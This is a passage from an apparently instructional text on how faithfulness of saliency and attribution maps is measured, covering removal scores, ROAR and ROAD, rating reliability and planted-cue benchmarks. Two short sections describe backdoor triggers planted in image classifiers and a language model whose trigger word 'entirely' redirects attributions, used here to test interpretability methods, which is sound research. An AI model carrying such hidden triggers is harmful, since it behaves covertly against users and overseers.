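A map can be stable or satisfy axioms and still mark the wrong features. For example, a map that gives every pixel an equal share of the output satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that axioms alone cannot establish faithfulness and that researchers have to estimate it on the actual model and data. The usual way is to remove the features a map marks and see how the output changes.

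### Deletion and insertion curves

To plot a deletion curve, researchers start with the complete image, remove the pixels the map scores highest, record the model's output, and repeat with the next highest until little remains. If the map ranks the important features first, the output falls early. For an insertion curve, they start with a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so the output should rise early if the map is good. They usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

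Tomsett and colleagues use a close relative, the area over the perturbation curve. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps, the score for one image is

$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big[ f(x) - f(x^{(k)}) \big],$$

and higher is better. Take the goldfinch classifier from the first section. Its map of contributions ranks the head and the wing above the thistle, and removing them in that order takes the logit from 11 to 11, 1 and 0, for a score of 5.25. The map of slopes ranks the thistle first, which gives 10, 10 and 0 and a score of 3.25. The slopes lose because the test removes whole regions and a slope describes only tiny changes.

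### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Other scores look at a single selection, such as the ten highest-scoring words of a sentence. Let $S$ be the selected features and $f_S(x)$, as before, the output when only those features keep their values. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f_{S^c}(x), \qquad \text{sufficiency loss} = f(x) - f_S(x).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output score when you remove the features the map selects. It should be high if those features are necessary in the everyday sense. Sufficiency loss is the drop when you remove everything else, and it should be low if the selected features are enough on their own.

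Now apply both to a map that selects only $x_1$, for the AND and OR functions at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$:

| Function | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 (best possible) | 0 (worst possible) |
| AND | 1 (worst possible) | 1 (best possible) |

For OR, keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1, but so does removing $x_1$, because $x_2$ is enough on its own. For AND, the output falls to 0 whether we remove $x_1$ or keep only $x_1$. A map that selects only $x_1$ therefore scores well on keeping and badly on removal for OR, and the reverse for AND. A map that selects both features scores perfectly on both tests for both functions, as would any map that selects the whole input, so comparisons are fair only between selections of the same size.

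Infidelity tests the numbers in the map instead of a selection. Draw a random change $I$ to the input, use the scores $R_i$ to predict how far the output will fall, and average the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \Big( \sum_i I_i R_i - \big[ f(x) - f(x - I) \big] \Big)^2 \Big].$$

Lower values are better, and which method does best depends largely on the distribution of the changes $I$. If $I$ removes one feature at a time, the best scores are $(1, 1)$ for AND and $(0, 0)$ for OR, which are exactly the occlusion scores. If $I$ always removes both features, any two scores that sum to 1 are perfect, including the $(1/2, 1/2)$ of integrated gradients and Shapley values. If all three removals are equally likely, the best scores are $(2/3, 2/3)$ for AND and $(1/3, 1/3)$ for OR, and none of these three methods produces them.

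Measures of faithfulness can conflict even when the model is an ordinary function. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four on/off features whose output never falls when a feature is switched on, and give three maps of one output. The first map scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency loss and the third on comprehensiveness.

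### Inputs the model never saw

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests because an altered photograph is unlike the training data, so the model's output may fall even if the evidence for it is still in the photograph.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. So most of the information was still in the images, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen anything like them.

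The problem is worse because it doesn't affect every map equally. Removing sharp specks scattered across the image may disrupt the network's output more than removing a solid patch, even if the specks mark no better evidence.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues called their test ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map is good, the new network should have little left to learn from. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

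These are the accuracies on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels, where lower is better for the map:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

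Three popular methods did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't beat random either, when applied to the gradient or to integrated gradients. The two winners also use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. (The paper says that the three methods lose to random at every level of removal. In its own figures, guided backpropagation is slightly ahead when only 10% of the pixels go.)

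Part of this result comes from how the test handles signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so the last 10% left in the image were the pixels with the most negative scores. In a gradient map, those can matter as much as the most positive ones. When they squared the scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to the signed rankings, and a heatmap of absolute values is somewhat better than the table suggests.

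Squaring accounts for only a small part of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have over the other methods. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the rest, but they noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread widely over the image. A new network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't guess a whole missing object, such as a bird, that way.

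This favors smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to compare a new method with existing ones. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the new method, but smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, so a better score after blurring is weak evidence that the map explains the model better.

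### What retraining changes about the question

ROAR scores a map of one network by training another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't drop.

In the earlier example, a classifier sees images made of two identical halves and uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left half, but when that half is removed, a new network learns to use the right half and does just as well, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. Similarly, if the wolf classifier's map marks the snow, a network trained on photographs without snow can learn to recognise the wolves, and ROAR would penalise the map that revealed the classifier's reliance on snow. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing pixels in growing amounts and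 looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which shows when the last copy of the evidence has gone. That helps to find duplicated evidence, but it doesn't show which copy the original network used.

Hooker and colleagues compared the test with and without retraining on artificial data. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even though the first features removed were uninformative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove. They take this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading.

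But in a linear model, replacing a feature with a constant can change the output only if the feature has a non-zero weight, so the fitted model did use the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and the model could use the uninformative ones to cancel that noise in the others. The test without retraining therefore correctly detected which features this model depends on, while ROAR was correct about which features carry information about the label. Someone who must judge a particular model's output needs to know which features that model depends on.

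ROAR also can't score a single map, only a method over a whole dataset.

### Replacing pixels without leaving visible holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, removal leaves a grey patch in its place, and the new network uses the patch's position to get the answer. The good map gets a bad score because accuracy stays high.

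They describe this with mutual information, written $I(A; C)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $C$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after removal. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third would offset the second, but it is zero when the altered image reveals the mask, as it does when every missing pixel has the same conspicuous colour.

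Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The result looks more like an ordinary photograph, so the original network can also process it better. They found that they could then skip the retraining with little effect on the results, which saved up to 99% of the computation. Rankings also became more consistent. Under the older procedure, the order of integrated gradients and two of its smoothed versions depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, but with ROAD it was the same either way.

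ROAD is the more useful of the two replies to the objection for a reader with one map, because it tests the original network. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps. Filling a small hole from its surroundings can also restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues took their approach from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree before trusting a test. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images.

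Small changes to the procedure changed the ranking of the methods. Replacing the highest-scoring pixels with the dataset's average put gradient × input first, while replacing them with random colours put SHAP first. When the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient × input ranked last.

They found two likely causes for this reversal. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge visible, so methods that mark edges do badly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. The same methods give low scores to large areas of plain colour, whose removal hardly affects the network's output, so they do well when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. The sign of the scores also matters, because Gradient × input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores,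 and the lowest-first order removes those at the start. If those pixels are evidence against the class, removing them should raise the output, but the output can barely rise when the network is already more than 99% confident, as it was on 59% of the images.

To measure agreement between images, Tomsett and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each image and computed Krippendorff's alpha,

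$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, and part of that came from the edge detector, which usually ranked low. Without it, the highest was 0.37.

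A low alpha means that a method's average score is a poor guide to any particular map. It doesn't show that the metric is wrong, since one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships. Disagreement between metrics is a more serious problem. Another metric, faithfulness, is the correlation between the pixels' scores and the drop in output when each pixel alone changes. For SHAP maps, its correlation with the deletion score was 0.00, and the highest for any method was 0.34, so the two metrics don't measure the same thing.

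These results all come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general law. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same alpha and proposes changes to the network's training to make the rankings agree better. As with robust training, the more reliable scores are then for a different network from the original.

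### A case study on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran into several of these problems with a real medical task. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans. They removed 5% of the patches at a time in four ways. The first three were replacing the patches with black, with white, and with the scan's darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, changes no pixels but stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches.

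The table gives areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and gradient attention rollout is a class-specific version of attention rollout.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
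| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and the scores are all close to one third, which is the average confidence of a three-class network whose output doesn't depend on the image. The first few patches probably disrupted the network so much that it no longer mattered which ones they were. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random here and clearly better than random in the other three rows.

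Poolpol and colleagues also report that the order of the top two methods depends on the replacement. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row, so it is unclear which is better. It is safer to conclude that a bad replacement can hide a large difference between a useful map and a random one. The researchers prefer attention masking as the most principled option. It avoids strange pixel values, but a scan with most of its patches missing is still an unusual input.

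Another pitfall is that deletion curves follow the model's confidence in one class, which favours maps made for that class over class-agnostic ones. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, and found that much of these methods' lead had come from being made for the class being scored. Under attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and gradient attention rollout's to 0.409, about level with plain attention rollout at 0.413.

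In one malignant case shown in the paper, all the class-specific maps highlight the lesion, yet the methods' scores differ widely, so a clinician couldn't have picked the better methods by eye. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans. A map can be faithful to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but the ranking of methods may not hold for a better model.

### Checking attributions by steering internal features

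Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many, to extract 32,768 features at one layer. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and computed attributions for the probes' outputs. Then they raised one feature at a time in GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the gap between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

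For the non-linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input ranked 116 features in fairly similar orders, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the steering effect were only 0.28 for SHAP, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × input, and the last was not significant. None of the three predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that any of them is faithful.

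That conclusion is sound, because methods can share a mistake, but the low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The attributions explain the probe, while the steering effects are measured on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because GPT-2 is the system people want to understand. But an attribution could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still correlate poorly with the steering effects, because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Also measuring how steering changes the probe's output would have shown whether the low correlations came from this difference or from unfaithful attributions.

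They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. The attributions identified changed features much better after additions than after deletions. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outranked one whose activation hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although GPT-2's logits moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

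### The choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should match the model's behaviour, but a heatmap alone doesn't show which claim about that behaviour is being made. Selecting $x_1$ could mean that the output depends on $x_1$ or that $x_1$ is enough to produce it. Someone has to choose a meaning before computing a score, and different choices lead to different scores.

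They show that eight existing scores each fill it with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. In their notation,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, f) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu} \big[ \ell(\omega; f) \big],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ generates the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates. Some of the eight look like this:

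| Score | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Drop in output | None needed |
| Sufficiency loss | Only selected features kept | Drop in output (lower is better) | None needed |
| Deletion curve | Top features removed, in growing numbers | Drop in output | Mean |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored, in growing numbers | Output | Mean |
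| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared error of the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Drop in output, paired with the group's total score | Correlation |

ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

This explains the reversal between AND and OR, where the two scores test different claims, but it explains less of what Tomsett and colleagues found. Average colour and random colours are two ways of hiding the same pixels, and nobody reading a heatmap means to make a claim about only one of them. Shanklin and colleagues allow that scores can also differ because of error, but they don't say whether the choice of replacement changes the claim being tested or introduces error.

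### How a use narrows the choice: credit denials

The three choices needn't be arbitrary, because the purpose of an explanation can settle some of them. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice lists the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and divides the difference among factors such as credit history. It then names the factors with the largest shares.

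A notice is meant to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. The guidance supports this with an example that uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and so does the aim of showing people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, which would be harder to justify.

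When factors interact, knowing the purpose of the explanation isn't enough to settle the matter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the first pair's 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

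The removal scores divide over this case too. The complete application is 9.5 points above the reference:

| Reasons named | Drop when they are corrected | Points they produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, late payments | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 |

The second notice scores better on comprehensiveness. The first scores better on sufficiency and is also the one chosen using Shapley values. The second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, but measuring the effect of correcting one factor at a time doesn't always work. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask lenders who use Shapley values to justify how they treat joint effects. Most published removal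 scores lack even that justification.

### What to report alongside a removal score

As Sarpong and Commey recommend, a published map should come with its baseline and other assumptions. A removal score adds choices of its own, and a reader can't interpret it without them:

- **The claim.** State whether the score tests necessity, sufficiency or the size of each contribution, and why the intended use calls for that.
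- **The output.** Say whether the curve follows a logit or a probability, and for which class. Compare class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones only after removing the advantage of knowing the class.
- **The ranking.** Give the order of removal, the size of the steps and the share of the input removed, and say whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores.
- **The replacement.** Name what fills the holes, and repeat the test with at least one alternative. If the ranking of methods changes, report both rankings.
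- **The controls.** Run a random order and an edge detector through the same procedure. On the breast scans, a deletion score of 0.347 looked as good as 0.336 until one saw that random removal scored 0.355 in the first case and 0.512 in the second.
- **The network.** Say whether the score comes from the original network or from a retrained one.
- **The spread.** Show how much the score varies between images. For a decision about one person or one scan, show the curve for that input, because the method's average may not apply to it.

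## Testing the map against features the model is known to use

Removal scores are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance which features the model uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the feature themselves. They can stamp a small mark on the training photographs of one class, so that the network learns to rely on the mark, and then check whether the saliency map highlights it. They can also rewire a network so that only one part of the image can affect the output.

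Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that adds a timestamp to the corner of its images. The centre's X-rays show cancer far more often, so a network may learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. Developers who know about the timestamp can check for this without a saliency map, by comparing the network's outputs with and without the timestamp. They need a map to find cues they haven't thought of, but nobody can score a map on unknown cues, so the closest substitute is to test it on a cue planted in the data.

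### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A mark that predicts the label perfectly isn't enough for this test, because the network may ignore it if the rest of the image predicts the label too. A faithful map would then leave the mark dark. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in earlier tests. In one dataset, the background perfectly separated dogs from birds, and the test treated a map as correct if it marked only the background. But a network trained on that dataset was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which introduced an early benchmark made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. A network that classifies backgrounds can ignore the object even when the object also predicts the label.

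Their solution is to spoil the labels first. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. Then they alter the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive. A network that ignores the watermark can't expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r),$$

which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. Any network that does better must be using the watermark, unless it was lucky. On $N$ test images, the probability of reaching an accuracy of $p$ by luck is at most

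$$\sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N - n}.$$

With 200 images and $p^* = 0.5$, a network would reach 60% by luck about once in 350 tries, and 95% practically never.

The network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class, so the correct region is where the watermark appears or would have appeared. If each class has its own watermark, the correct region includes the locations of all the watermarks.

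### Bird photographs with random labels

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with completely random labels ($r = 0.5$). For each network, they altered a region of the positive images with a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. For these, the researchers computed the share of each map's total absolute score that fell inside the altered region. They expected this share to be close to 100%.

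None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a perfect score of 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect.

However, even when the network is highly accurate, a faithful map may put less than 100% of the attribution on the planted feature. Suppose the watermark adds 10 points to the logit and the bird's plumage adds or subtracts up to 3. If the threshold is halfway between the watermark's adding 10 points and adding none, the network is right every time, yet a faithful map of contributions can give the plumage 3/13 of the total, or 23%. This could explain some of SHAP's shortfall. The other methods' results are harder to excuse. As the network came to rely on the planted feature and its accuracy rose during training,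 the share of attribution inside the region should have risen too, but it rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks.

The maps often failed to reflect a watermark's absence, even where they marked its presence. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark but can't easily add one. A map could therefore mislead people about why the model gave a negative answer.

The researchers also made the labels only partly random, so that the birds became informative again. To decide how much credit the planted feature should then get, they treated the altered region and the rest of the image as two players whose payoff is the network's accuracy. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the altered region and at most $r$ with the rest alone. The altered region's Shapley value is then at least

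$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r),$$

and because the total is 0.5, its share is at least $1.5 - r$. Only SHAP with watermarks clearly followed this trend. The comparison is a loose one, since it divides accuracy over a dataset while a map divides a single output.

In a similar test on text, the same researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This network mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, so attention to a neighbouring word may still carry information about the article. Even so, a person reading the attention weights would not have discovered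 that the network relied on the articles.

### Cues the user doesn't suspect

In these tests, the researchers knew which feature the model used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who does not know that the network they received relies on a hospital tag to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The tag is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

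They planted three cues, each tied to one class: a tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. To verify that a network $f$ relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the cue's class $j$, and measured how often the answer changed to that class:

$$\Pr\big[f(x \text{ with the cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big].$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is a more direct check than accuracy because it changes only the cue.

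The table shows how closely maps of images with the tag matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, measured by structural similarity. The first number in each pair is for a network that relies on the tag, and the second is for one that doesn't.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
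| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation marks the tag more strongly than the other methods do even for networks that ignore it, so its lead in the first numbers doesn't make it the best detector. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the network that didn't use it than for the one that did. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless the reader can compare the map with one from a network known to ignore the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

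Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps of images without the tag, to imitate the engineer who suspects nothing. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the first three methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted the engineer. They class the lower figures as weak similarity, so the maps do differ, but maps of two normal networks might differ just as much. They advise using maps only to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, by taking images that contain the cue and computing maps for the class it is tied to.

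*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But it compares explanations from spurious and normal networks, and an engineer who receives a suspicious network seldom has a normal one as well.

A cue that always appears in the same place is easier to find. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on pictures in which a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the corner means "automobile". In pictures with the square, the gradient map peaked inside it 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%. In pictures without the square, they still peaked in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, presumably because the network uses that corner whether or not the square is there. A map that highlights an empty corner could alert even someone who had never seen the square that the network relies on that corner.

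### Watermarks that light up regardless

In a well-known case, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and its users credited it with exposing the network's use of the watermark as a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the method would highlight a watermark even if it did not help distinguish the classes. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none.

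The next table shows how well the networks did on each kind of test data. The score is the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat.

| Training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
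| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network clearly learned the shortcut, since its score drops by 13 points when the watermark stops predicting the animal. The researchers then calculated the ratio of the average importance inside the watermarked area to the average over the whole image, using integrated gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and two other methods. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

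Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous structure in the image drives the maps, not what the network learned. But a feature can affect an output without being informative about the label. The network that had never seen a watermark did worse when watermarks appeared, and worst when they were mostly on dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed its output towards "cat". A map that marks the watermark could then be faithful. This excuse works less well for the network trained with watermarks on half of each class, whose score hardly changed. In any case, highlighting a watermark does not by itself reveal a shortcut. (The researchers also took absolute values, so a watermark that counted for "dog" in one network and for "cat" in another would look the same.)

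### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong output whenever a trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ImageNet classifiers to output "bullfrog" for images containing a smiley emoji and "albatross" for images containing a clownfish. Each trigger was a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, inserted at a random place in about one in 3,000 training images. The researchers blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp outline. The four patch triggers produced the planted output on 92% to 98% of validation images, which is evidence that the network used them.

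Casper and colleagues then applied 16 methods from Captum to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and correlated each map with a mask of the patch on 100 images. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other perturbation methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The rest, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did not. Occlusion did well partly because it suits features like the patch, which is compact and the only evidence for the answer. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

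A useful map can also score poorly. If a map marked only the emoji's smile, an engineer would find the trigger at once, but the map would correlate poorly with the mask. Two of the four triggers also work only on one kind of image. A green star, for example, makes the model label a wallet "orangutan" but doesn't affect its labels for other objects. The model's output then depends on both the star and the wallet, like the AND function, so a faithful map should mark the wallet too, which would lower its score.

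*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses triggers. It argues that a benchmark's correct answers must be verifiable and that earlier benchmarks fell short of this. Knowing the correct answer also lets researchers check other tests of saliency maps. In one setting of *AttributionLab* (2023), integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on the deletion and insertion tests but seventh when scored against the known answer.

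### Newer benchmarks and transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues list six earlier benchmarks, of which only FunnyBirds combines artificial images with a vision transformer. None covers newer transformer designs.

For text, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success with transformers, using a version of integrated gradients applied to attention heads. In a normal sentence, the method gives most of the credit to the word "brilliant". When the trigger word "entirely" is added, the credit moves to the trigger. The trigger also matters more in networks with the backdoor than in clean ones.

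Recent image benchmarks vary in how well they establish what the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pages and assumes that the network uses the whole shape, but a network can recognise a triangle by one corner. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and adds a cue (a coloured patch, a matching background or a tint) that predicts the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. A second test set assigns the cues at random, so a drop in accuracy there shows how much the network relies on them. But a tint covers the whole image, so no heatmap of locations can single it out.

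### Image grids and disconnected networks

Controlling the network's connections gives a stronger guarantee than controlling its data. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, began with an existing test that arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. For each class in the grid, the score is the share of positive importance that falls in the right cell,

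$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{grid}} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive score of pixel $p$. A uniform map gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 1. But if two cells contain different breeds of dog, the second dog can raise the first breed's logit, and a faithful map would mark both.

Their own version, DiFull, removes this possibility. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classifier, so nothing outside a cell can affect that cell's logits. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that marks one of these photographs when explaining the output for the other's cell is wrong, because the marked photograph cannot affect that output.

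Grad-CAM marks both photographs. It gives each feature map the same weight at every location, so feature maps that respond to the class in the first cell also highlight the second photograph, although the gradient there is zero. This error arises when the later layers treat locations differently. In a network that averages its last feature maps over the whole image, both photographs would contribute and Grad-CAM would be right.

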